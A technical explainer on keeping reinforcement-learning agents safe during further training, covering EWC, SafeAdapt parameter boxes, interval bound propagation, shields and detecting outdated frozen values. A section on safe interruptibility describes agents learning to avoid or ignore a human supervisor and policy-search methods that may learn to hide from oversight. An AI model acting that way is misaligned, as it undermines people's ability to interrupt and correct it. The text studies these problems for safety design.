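| Reward and safety | Became safer on the current target but did worse on the others |
| Reward, safety and EWC | Became safer on the current target and did almost as well on the others |

Only the last strategy improved on the original policy across all four targets when reward and cost were counted together. EWC without a safety objective again failed to keep the robot safe. Unlike Coursey's experiments, this comparison also isolates the effect of adding EWC to a safety objective. The main effect was that training on one target no longer worsened performance on the others. Among the 128 weights feeding the policy's outputs, those with higher importance had changed less, as expected with EWC.

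The protection slowed learning. Where the original policy was unsafe, the arm took longer to become safe with EWC than without it, because EWC also protected that policy's mistakes.

In a second task, the arm had to grasp a small box without hitting its stand. On the real robot, success rose from 20% to 60% after adaptation, and the average collision cost fell to zero. These figures come from five runs with the box in one position. Josifovski and colleagues compared the full method only with no further learning, so the result doesn't show what EWC contributed. The method also assumes that real-world conditions stay within the range simulated in training, and it can't detect when they don't.

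Both this method and the ones tested by Wołczyk and colleagues protect only the policy network, so the networks that estimate values can still change. That works when a separate policy chooses the actions. The delivery robot chooses actions by comparing Q-values, so its designer would have to protect the Q-network and should check the order of the Q-values at B after every round of training.

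## Proving that parameter changes leave safe actions in place

EWC's penalty discourages harmful changes to a network but never rules them out, so the designer has to recheck the protected states after every round of training. SafeAdapt, the method that Anisimov and colleagues propose, does the checking in advance. It calculates how far each parameter can move before an unsafe action might overtake the safe ones, then keeps training within those limits. It has three steps:

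1. A program uses the designer's labelling function to list the safe actions in each safety-critical state.
2. It finds a range for each parameter, centred on the safe policy's value. For every combination of values within these ranges, the top-ranked action in every listed state must be safe. Together the ranges form a box, which Anisimov and colleagues call a Rashomon set.
3. The agent trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, the program moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest end.

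The list of critical states has to include those the safe policy never visits, because training changes which states the agent visits. If the list is complete, the guarantee holds wherever the agent starts and whatever it learns from the new task.

### A box for the two junctions

The robot with two weights has w = (2, −3), so its estimate for the shortcut at B is −1. Suppose the detour's estimate stays at 8. If w₁ can move by up to α₁ and w₂ by up to α₂, the shortcut's estimate can rise to at most −1 + α₁ + α₂. The detour therefore keeps the higher estimate as long as α₁ + α₂ is below 9.

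SafeAdapt maximises the sum of log αᵢ to find the box with the largest volume. Here both half-widths are just under 4.5, so w₁ can go up to about 6.5. Training at N pushes w₁ towards 12, but clipping stops it at 6.5, where the estimate for B's shortcut is 3.5. Clipping would stop w₁ at the same point if N's shortcut were worth 30 or 1,000, whereas a large enough reward can overcome EWC's penalty when λ is fixed.

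However, the box also keeps N's estimate at 6.5 instead of 12. If the other road at N is worth 8, the robot will never learn to prefer the shortcut, even though it is better. The exact solution, (12, −13), lies outside the box. A box limits each weight separately, so it can't make a large increase in w₁ conditional on a decrease in w₂.

The largest box isn't always the most useful. With α₁ = 8.9 and α₂ = 0.05, the box is far smaller, but N's estimate can reach 10.9 and the robot takes the right road at both junctions.

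*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with the search method that SafeAdapt later adopted. The boxes kept growing for 1,000 search steps, but the ones that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. The later steps mostly widened the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task could still barely change.

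Knowing something about the next task helps in choosing a box. In one digit-recognition experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the next task's data to estimate which weights it would need, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy on that task averaged 0.73, compared with 0.20 for a box found without the sample. A designer who knows that the robot will train at N next could likewise fix w₂ and give nearly all the room to w₁. In each search, Anisimov and colleagues kept the last box that passed their safety check, so an earlier one may have been more useful.

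### Interval bound propagation

With two weights, the highest possible estimate is a simple sum. In a network with several layers, each layer's output is multiplied by the next layer's weights, and finding the exact worst case quickly becomes impractical. Interval bound propagation finds a safe overestimate instead, by calculating a range for every number in the network:

1. Start with the state's features, which are fixed, and the allowed range of each weight.
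2. Multiply and add the ranges. The product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. For example, [2, 3] times [−1, 4] gives [−3, 12].
3. Apply the layer's activation function to both ends of the result. This works for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Repeat for each layer until every action has a range of possible scores. Then give each safe action its lowest score and each unsafe action its highest. If a safe action still comes first, it comes first everywhere in the box.

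In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used this technique to prove that small changes to an image could not change a network's answer. They kept the weights fixed and varied the inputs. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) applied the same arithmetic to the weights to limit forgetting.

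With ranges for the weights, the calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. On two digit-recognition tasks, training took Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues about 43 seconds in total, including 13 to find the box, compared with 15 seconds for EWC.

The ranges always include every possible score, but they can be much too wide. Suppose a network has one hidden value, h, equal to a weight of 2 times an input of 1. The safe action's score is 2h and the unsafe action's is h, so the safe action wins whenever h is positive. If the weight can move by 1 in either direction, h lies between 1 and 3. The safe score then ranges from 2 to 6 and the unsafe score from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so the test fails, even though the safe score is always twice the unsafe one. This happens because the method computes each range separately, ignoring that both scores depend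 on the same h. The test passes only if the weight can move by less than 2/3 in either direction, although any limit below 2 would be safe.

Gowal and colleagues remove this error by calculating a range for the difference between the two scores, which here is h. Errors from earlier layers remain, and they grow with the depth of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen, because even a small range in those layers becomes a very wide one at the output. Anisimov and colleagues mention tighter methods that could replace interval bound propagation but need more computation.

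### How much probability the safe actions need

An action that ranks first is either safe or not, and this yes-or-no result doesn't tell the search which way to adjust the ranges. SafeAdapt therefore converts the scores to probabilities and adds up those of the safe actions. This total changes smoothly as the parameters move. If m actions are safe, the top-ranked action must be safe whenever

total probability of the safe actions > m/(1 + m)

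If the unsafe actions have a combined probability below 1/(1 + m), the average probability of a safe action is above 1/(1 + m). At least one safe action is therefore above this threshold, and every unsafe action is below it.

With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If their probabilities add up to 0.7, one of them has a probability of at least 0.35, and no unsafe action can have more than 0.3. The threshold can't be lower without more information, because two safe actions and one unsafe action would tie if each had a probability of 1/3.

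SafeAdapt applies a single threshold to all states, based on the largest number of safe actions in any state. On Frozen Lake, where the agent has four moves and most squares beside a hole have three safe ones, the threshold is 0.75. The same threshold applies to a square with only one safe move, although 0.5 would be enough.

A total below the threshold proves nothing by itself. Anisimov and colleagues give two policies for a state with two safe actions and one unsafe one:

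| Policy | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Total for safe actions | Top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

Policy B has the higher total but is the unsafe one, because its safe probability is split more evenly. The designer can conclude that the top action is unsafe only if the total is below 1/(1 + u), where u is the number of unsafe actions. That limit is 0.5 here, so any total from 0.5 to 2/3 is inconclusive. The paper's Proposition 1(4) states that any policy at or below the threshold is unsafe, but policy A is a counterexample. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on that statement, because its proof uses only totals above the threshold.

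Policy A can still pass the test if the program multiplies its scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the scores in the same order but gives the top action a larger share of the probability. With a factor of 10, policy A's total rises to 0.76 and policy B's falls to 0.44. The settings that Anisimov and colleagues list suggest that they used the smallest factor between 10 and 1,000 at which the original policy passed.

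The search then alternates between widening the ranges and increasing a penalty when the worst-case total falls too low. These steps can overshoot, so the program checks the final box again, this time using the ranking itself.

### Ten agents on a frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one task, then adapted them to a second using unrestricted PPO, PPO with EWC, or SafeAdapt. Before adaptation, they trained the original policies directly on the labelled safe actions until those policies were safe in every critical state. The box therefore protected behaviour that came from the labels as well as from trial and error.

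In Frozen Lake, the holes move between the two tasks, and the input includes a number identifying the task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects apples on a 5×5 grid and has to avoid the poisoned ones. It sees where the apples are but gets no task number. The table gives averages for greedy policies after adaptation, with safety measured on the old task:

| Environment and method | Share of critical states kept safe | Share of safe trajectories | Reward on old task | Reward on new task |
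|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8, unrestricted | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
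| Frozen Lake 8×8, EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the 4×4 lake, a small loss in the first column goes with a much worse result in the second. The standard map in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* has eight squares next to a hole. If Anisimov and colleagues used that map, 0.88 means that each unrestricted agent lost its safe choice on one square. That was enough to send nine of the ten agents into a hole.

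Six of the ten EWC agents stayed safe, but only three reached the old goal, so at least three avoided the holes without reaching it. All ten SafeAdapt agents stayed safe, as the proof guarantees, and nine still reached the goal.

The comparison is a weak test of EWC because Anisimov and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, λ = 5,000, and calculated the importance scores from states the agent had met in training, not specifically from the critical ones. A stronger penalty or better-chosen states might have kept more agents safe, but EWC would still not guarantee safety.

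SafeAdapt had much less practical benefit in Poisoned Apple. Unrestricted training and EWC both lost some safe choices, but only in states that the greedy agents never reached, so no agent picked up a poisoned apple. SafeAdapt also didn't preserve performance on the old task, where its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training.

SafeAdapt did worse than the other methods on the new task only on the 8×8 lake. Each run either succeeds or fails, and an average of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33 matches seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs. The lower average is probably due to a single agent failing. All three lake sizes used the same network and training settings, so we can't tell whether the box was too tight or the larger lake needed a bigger network.

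### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a finite list of states, correct labels for all of them and at least one safe action in each. These conditions are easy to break. Gymnasium's lake is slippery by default, so a move can send the agent sideways. On the standard map, one square lies between two holes. Every move from that square risks a fall on slippery ice, so SafeAdapt can't certify any policy there. Labels written for firm ice would count two of those moves as safe, and the certificate would protect a dangerous move.

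With camera images, the designer can't list every state and would have to test a sample. Suppose an entire box passes on 1,000 randomly drawn critical states that weren't used to find it. The statistical bound that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use then lets the designer be 95% confident that every policy in the box is safe in at least 96.1% of such states, but B could be among the remaining 3.9%.

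The certificate also covers only the old task. When the holes move, the agent has to discover the new ones by falling into them, and the box doesn't prevent this. Anisimov and colleagues measured reward and success on the new task, but not how many times the agent fell while learning it. If the new task gives the network the same input as the old one but requires a different action, the box can even stop the agent from learning that action. For example, after a crew repairs the shortcut, B looks the same to the robot, so every policy in the box still takes the detour.

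*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Margellos, 2025) bounds the probability that a policy for a new task violates a safety requirement by limiting how much more likely the policy can make any action than a base policy does. The bound weakens as episodes get longer because these increases multiply. If each action can become at most 10% more likely, a particular sequence of 50 actions can become up to 117 times more likely. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method that can adapt both the policy and its safety certificate, a neural network. It first tries to repair only the certificate's last layer. If this fails, it also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both for the new region.

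The box is not guaranteed to contain a policy that can do the new task, or even one that can still do the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle a sequence of tasks by finding a box for each one and keeping only the region where all the boxes overlap, so the room for learning shrinks with every protected task. Anisimov and colleagues tested only one change of task, so their results don't show how quickly that room runs out.

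Finally, the guarantee applies only when the agent takes its top-ranked action. PPO explores by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities, so an agent can take unsafe actions throughout training even if its greedy policy never leaves the box. Policy A passes the test after the program multiplies its scores by 10, but an agent that samples from the original probabilities takes the unsafe action 40% of the time.

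## Setting exploration around protected states

SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the action that an agent ranks first. A frozen Q-value has the same limit, because it fixes part of the ranking and exploration deliberately ignores the ranking. A designer who has protected a state must still decide which actions the agent may try there.

### Visiting, trying and learning

Update blocking stops the agent from learning from what happens in a protected state, but it doesn't stop the agent from visiting that state or trying actions there. The robot still drives to B, and with ε-greedy exploration it still occasionally takes the shortcut. An accident does the same damage whether or not the road's Q-value is frozen.

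Suppose a protected state has four actions, one of them unsafe, and ε = 0.1. The agent explores on one visit in ten, and when it does, it picks the unsafe action one time in four, so the probability of a random unsafe act is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 per visit. Over 100 visits, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. B has only two roads, so the probability there is 0.05 per visit. One crossing in ten ends in an accident, so the robot has a 39% chance of at least one accident in 100 visits, even if both Q-values are correct and frozen.

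It is better to restrict random actions in protected states to safe ones than to lower ε everywhere. The chance of a random unsafe act in those states is then zero, and ε can stay at 0.1 in all others. Cutting the 92% to 1% by lowering ε everywhere would require an ε of about 0.0004, and the agent would hardly explore at all.

This doesn't break the convergence proofs for Q-learning, because their requirement to keep trying every action doesn't apply to frozen entries. The other estimates can still converge, except those for places the robot can reach only by the shortcut.

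### Two loops that keep a wrong value wrong

A Q-value influences which experiences the agent has, and a block determines whether the agent learns from them. If the frozen Q-value is wrong, these two effects can reinforce each other.

An agent avoids a state whose value is frozen too low. If a crew repairs the shortcut but its value stays frozen at −1, a greedy robot never detects the repair, and the program discards any evidence an exploring robot collects there.

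Ordinary learners have a milder form of this problem, called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that the bias runs in one direction because a learner keeps choosing an option it overrates, so experience corrects the error, but avoids an option it underrates. It proves that the bias remains even if the learner still samples the poor-looking option, but less often. The 2024 version cites experiments on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on risk-taking by executives.

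An ordinary ε-greedy robot eventually recovers from a low estimate, but a robot with a frozen value never does. If an accident has just lowered the shortcut's estimate to −46 and the crew then repairs the road, five good crossings lift the estimate above 8, which takes about 100 visits with ε = 0.1.

Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but makes learners more likely to keep choosing options that really are poor. At B, that would mean more accidents. The robot loses only 2 per trip by avoiding a repaired shortcut, so a designer may reasonably accept some of the bias there.

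In a neural network, excessive caution can spread from dangerous states to safe ones. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a DQN to cross small islands without stepping into the water. Penalties early in training left it with low Q-values for every state. It learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended, and it rarely reached the goal. A second agent also received its distance from the nearest water as an input. It learned low values only for the risky squares, explored more of the island and found the best policy. Neither agent had frozen values, so the experiment is evidence for the loop between excessive caution and limited exploration, but not for the effect of blocking updates.

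Blocking adds a second loop, which ordinary learners escape. If the program freezes the shortcut's value at 8.625 after three lucky crossings, the robot takes the shortcut on 95% of visits and has between nine and ten accidents per 100 visits. An ordinary learner would have left the shortcut after the first accident. With the value frozen at −1 and the same ε, the robot would have one accident in 200 visits.

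The high value also draws the robot towards B. The estimate at A, one move earlier, rises to 7.76, so the robot prefers the road to B over a bypass worth 7.5. That road is actually worth about −0.9 if the robot then takes the shortcut.

More exploration can't break either loop, because the program discards the extra experience. The designer has to change the frozen value or lift the block, ideally after a deliberate re-test.

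### A novelty bonus that never fades

Some agents explore by seeking novelty instead of acting at random. One simple method adds a bonus of β/√n to an action's Q-value, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so it favours actions the agent has rarely tried.

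A careless block can stop n from growing. If the program increases the count inside the function that updates the Q-value, skipping that function also skips the count. Suppose β = 20, the robot has taken the detour 10,000 times, and the program froze the shortcut at its correct value of −1 after four crossings:

| Number of crossings counted | Shortcut's total | Detour's total | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
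| 4 | −1 + 20/√4 = 9 | 8 + 20/√10,000 = 8.2 | Shortcut |
| 5 | −1 + 20/√5 = 7.94 | 8.2 | Detour |

If the program counts every crossing, the robot takes the shortcut once more and then returns to the detour for good. If it counts only updates, n stays at 4 and the total at 9, so the robot takes the shortcut on every visit and has an accident on an average of one visit in ten, even though the frozen value is right.

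Other agents receive the bonus as extra reward for reaching a rarely visited state. A frozen entry can't be updated by this reward, but the entries that lead to it can. If the count for B is stuck at 100, each arrival there earns a bonus of 2, and the estimate at A settles at 9.2 instead of 7.2. The robot then always prefers B to a bypass worth 8. With a working count, the bonus would fall to 0.8 at the 625th visit, and the robot would prefer the bypass after that.

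The program should therefore increase the count as soon as it logs the transition, before it checks whether the entry is frozen. An unsafe action should get no bonus. Bonuses based on a model's error in predicting the next state would fail in the same way if the block also kept the model from training on those transitions.

### Interruptions the agent should not learn from

A human supervisor can also control what the agent tries, but the agent may then learn to avoid the supervisor. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors.

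"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. The paper's interruption scheme has three parts: a function that says when to interrupt, a policy the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that the agent obeys an interruption.

Q-learning can meet this definition without changes. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot on half of its visits to B, which ends the trip with no reward. At A, Q-learning bootstraps from the highest Q-value at B, so its estimate stays at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, bootstraps from the action the robot takes next, including the forced stops. Ignoring exploration, it averages 8 and 0 to get 4, so its estimate at A settles at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If a bypass is worth 5, the Sarsa robot takes it and avoids its supervisor.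 Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it bootstrap from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the supervisor imposed.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any system that changes an agent's actions. Methods that judge a whole policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to the changes and may learn to hide from oversight. Q-learning ignores the changes. This is useful if they come from a supervisor, but it also means that a Q-learning agent won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

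Q-learning still has to try every action infinitely often. If the supervisor always stopped the robot from taking the shortcut, it would never learn the road's value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot disobey at a falling rate. On the nth visit to a state, they set

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 1, the detour has the higher Q-value and the supervisor always asks for the detour. The robot takes the shortcut only if it both disobeys and explores, and then picks that road at random:

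| Visit to B | Exploration rate ε | Chance of obeying θ | Chance of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

The last column is 1/(2n), and these chances add up to infinity, but very slowly. On average the robot takes the shortcut about five times in its first 10,000 visits and seven times in its first million. To keep exploring this much, it has a one in ten chance of ignoring an interruption on its hundredth visit. An alternative schedule uses ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the total number of steps. With both constants at 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

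A designer who has frozen the shortcut's value doesn't need this compromise at B, and the robot can obey every interruption there from the start.

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, but unlike update blocking, it isn't meant to preserve safe values. A safely interruptible robot still updates its estimate of the shortcut after three lucky crossings, so it can lose its safe behaviour. The definition also assumes that the reward describes the task correctly. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, only the human's interventions marked the forbidden zone as dangerous. An agent that ignored them when learning would have no reason to stay out once supervision ended.

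### Several agents, and discarded experience

In a system with several agents, one agent can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when the road is snowy.

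The definition of dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, and the update that follows a given state and action must not depend on how often people interrupt. Q-learning meets the second condition if each agent observes every agent's actions. An agent that observes only its own actions treats another agent's interruption as a change in the environment.

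Meeting the first condition is harder with more agents, because some combinations of actions occur only if every agent ignores an interruption and explores at the same time. For m agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues divide c and c′ by the mth root of n. In the worst case, the probability of such a combination then shrinks as 1/n², which has a finite sum, so the agents may stop trying it. Dividing by the 2mth root fixes this, because the probability then shrinks as 1/n, which has an infinite sum. For one agent, this is the square root Orseau and Armstrong used. With ten agents and both constants set to 1, each agent would still have a 63% chance of exploring on its 10,000th visit to a state, and a 63% chance of ignoring an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that their schedules assume an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that schedules that decay faster may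 work in practice.

One proposal for agents that see only their own actions is to discard every experience in which any agent was interrupted. This provably removes the influence of interruptions if, for a given state and action, the chance of an interruption does not depend on what happens next.

That condition is easy to break. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot take the shortcut and takes control only when an accident begins. If the program discards the interrupted crossings, only the accident-free ones remain, and the shortcut's average reward becomes 10. Discarding more than five in six accidents is enough to raise the average above the detour's 8. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias learning, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that it can make a state appear unreachable.

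A program should therefore discard an experience only for reasons known before the outcome. This may not be enough if the agent uses a neural network. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave networks to future work, but warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest sampling more often from experiences that occurred long after the last interruption.

### What to record for a forbidden action

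If the robot proposes the shortcut and a shield sends it down the detour instead, the program has to decide what to learn from the trip. The choice matters for every Q-value that isn't frozen, and for every Q-value in a network:

| What the program records | Where the shortcut's estimate goes | Robot's choice if the shield is removed |
|---|---|---|
| The detour, with its reward of 8 | It stays where it started | The detour, if the starting value is below 8 |
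| The shortcut, with the detour's reward of 8 | 8 | Either road, because they tie |
| The shortcut, with a penalty of −100 | −100 | The detour |
| The shortcut, with a value of 0 | 0 | The detour, because its value is above 0 |

The table assumes that the robot stores each Q-value separately. If a network estimates the Q-values instead, the shortcut's estimate can drift under the first method. The third method could also lower the estimates for harmless roads that look similar, as the early penalties did on the islands.

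*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compares the first and third methods in a two-player version of the game Snake, where each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples. While the agent's snake moves towards a junction, the shield calculates the lowest possible risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps for each exit. It then blocks every exit whose risk is above a threshold λ, or allows only the safest one if all are too risky. An ordinary shield only blocks exits, while an informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, so the agent updates values for actions it never took.

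The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the agent to win by cutting off the other snake, which is risky. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
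| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

The agent that never updated the values of forbidden actions did worst without its shield. Penalties helped, but they closed less than half of the gap to the agent trained without a shield, which had experienced real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were less effective because they applied to actions that might lead to a collision later, rather than to those that caused one immediately.

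A more cautious agent, rewarded mainly for eating apples, gave a similar result with one exception. Training with penalties from the strict shield greatly reduced its collisions after the shield was removed, but training with penalties from the permissive shield (λ = 0.5) did not. A permissive shield blocks few actions, so it leaves many risky ones unpenalised. Each result appears to come from a single trained agent, so some differences may be due to chance. Still, no form of shielded training matched unshielded training when the agents were run without the shield, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

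Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use the fourth method. Their system trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy to avoid unsafe states. Before each move, it estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the risk is within a limit, the agent goes ahead and learns in the usual way. If not, the backup policy chooses the action, and the program updates the task policy's Q-value for the rejected action towards zero. The target is therefore

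r + γ max Q(s′,a′) if the action is permitted, and 0 if it is not

One criticism of Recovery RL, an earlier method, is that it records the rejected action as if the agent had taken it. Early in training, a shield may let some unsafe actions through, and if these earn a high reward, the task policy can get stuck proposing them. Writing a zero for the rejected action removes this incentive. Unlike a freeze, it also lets the agent learn the action's real value later if the backup policy improves and the action becomes permitted.

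Like an untouched starting value, the zero misleads the agent if every safe action has a negative value. The task policy could then keep proposing the forbidden action, although the shield would still stop it. The convergence proof therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. In Goodall and Belardinelli's media-streaming test, the average return was about −21, so the assumption can't have held there unless they shifted the rewards for training. The remedy is again to leave forbidden actions out of the maximum, and also out of the greedy choice.

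If RECREG is given a model of how the environment works, it can limit the risk from the first step. If it has to learn the model from data, its guarantee requires many samples of every action in every state, including the unsafe ones. In small environments, it met its safety target in almost all tests. When both methods had a model of the environment, it collected more reward than a rival shield with formal guarantees in all four tasks compared.

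### Learning only from safe behaviour

A designer who already has a safe policy can limit the agent's exploration to actions that policy allows. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* starts from a behaviour policy meant to stay in safe states, which can be a set of rules, an existing controller or a network trained on safe recordings. This policy doesn't need to perform well, but it must be partly random so that the agent sees a variety of safe actions. When there are only a few possible actions, the method uses ε-greedy exploration restricted to the safe ones.

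The agent first learns its Q-values entirely from this behaviour, using the softened maximum described earlier. Only then does it derive a new policy, with

π(a|s) proportional to π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

where π_b is the behaviour policy with a small probability added for every action. The new policy favours actions with high Q-values, but stays close to the behaviour policy when λ is large.

On the frozen lake, the new policy reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy it had learned from. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the method was compared with other algorithms that learned from the same safe behaviour. With a choice of two actions, it consistently reached the best possible score, while most of the others failed or were unstable. It also kept the pole more upright than other agents with the same score. It did poorly in the two most restricted settings, probably because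 its estimate of the safe behaviour was inaccurate.

The formula doesn't rule out unsafe actions, because the added probability also applies to them. In the earlier example, the best safe action has a value of −5, while the untried unsafe action has a value of 0 and a probability of 1% under π_b. The new policy takes the unsafe action 60% of the time with λ = 1 and about 1.6% of the time with λ = 10. Neither FrozenLake nor CartPole normally gives negative rewards, so these tests would not have revealed the problem. The designer should set the probability of known unsafe actions to exactly zero before using the policy.

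### Keeping the shield in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safety filter, which does the same job as a shield, need not reduce final performance even though it restricts exploration. The proof requires a perfect filter, one that keeps the agent forever inside the largest set of states from which it can always avoid failure, and changes an action only if that action might take the agent out of the set.

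In the proof, the filter turns whatever the agent proposes into safe behaviour, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. The best filtered policy therefore earns as much as the best safe policy. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges with the filter.

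Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle quickly inside a walled area. One filter simulated each action followed by an attempt to stop. It allowed no violations during training in five runs of each task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered training. Training with either filter reached a final reward at least as high as training without one. In the circling task, the first filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time hitting walls.

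The proof applies only if the same filter stays on after training. At B, the filter turns the shortcut into the detour, so proposing either road earns 8. A policy that always proposes the shortcut is therefore as good as any other, and the reward doesn't favour changing it. If the designer removes the filter, a robot with that policy takes the dangerous shortcut every time.

The filter must also stay accurate, because a change to either road can make it outdated, just as it can make a frozen value outdated.

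## Finding and releasing outdated values

Suppose the designer has frozen both of B's entries, the detour at 8 and the shortcut at −1, and then one of the roads changes. The effect depends on which road changes.

### A repaired shortcut and a collapsed detour

If a crew repairs the shortcut so that it always gives a reward of 10, the robot earns 2 less per visit by staying on the detour, and the designer can correct the outdated value whenever it is convenient.

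If the detour collapses and now carries a penalty of 100 per trip, the loss is much larger. Suppose junction A has another exit worth 5. The robot's stored value for the road to B is still 7.2, so it takes that road and gets the equivalent of −90. That is 95 worse than the other exit, and the robot repeats the mistake on every trip.

An ordinary learner with α = 0.5 would soon stop taking the road from A. The first accident lowers the detour's estimate from 8 to −46, so the best value at B becomes the shortcut's −1. On the next trip, the target for the road from A is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the road's estimate falls from 7.2 to 3.15. From the third trip on, the robot takes the exit worth 5.

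With the block in place, B's highest Q-value stays at 8, so the accidents never affect the choices that lead to B. Ten moves from B, the robot still estimates a route there at 2.8 and prefers it to an alternative worth 2, although following it to the collapsed detour is worth about −35. An outdated safe action is therefore far more dangerous than an outdated unsafe one.

A collapse on the detour is also easier to detect than a repair to the shortcut. The robot keeps using the detour, so it encounters the collapse on its next trip. It can discover the repair only by crossing the shortcut, which it can't do if the designer restricts exploration to safe actions.

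### Logging errors without applying them

The program can detect outdated values with the least overhead by using the log it already keeps for frozen entries. For each transition, this log includes the error that an ordinary update would have used.

If a frozen value is right, its errors average zero. The detour has always yielded exactly 8, so its errors have all been zero. The collapse produces an error of −108, which is enough on its own to raise an alarm.

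The shortcut is harder to judge because its errors are large even when its value is right. A crossing without an accident gives an error of +11, and an accident gives −99. After the repair, every error is +11, but so are nine in ten errors on the old road. The designer should therefore choose the starting point of the test in advance, for instance the day the crew reports that it has finished. A run of 29 good crossings from that point is reasonable evidence of a repair, because it has less than a 5% chance on the old road. A program that instead checks continuously for such a run will find one on the unrepaired road after about 200 crossings on average.

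### A copy that learns but never acts

A second detector is an unfrozen copy of the Q-values that learns from the same experience but is never used to choose actions. It can show how a change at B affects values elsewhere. After the collapse, the copy's estimate for the road from A drops below 5, so the designer can see that the robot should stop going to B altogether.

Chance outcomes can mislead the copy as easily as any other learner. With α = 0.5, three lucky crossings are enough to set off a false alarm. Averaging the last 300 crossings makes false alarms very unlikely, but the copy then needs hundreds of crossings to detect a real repair.

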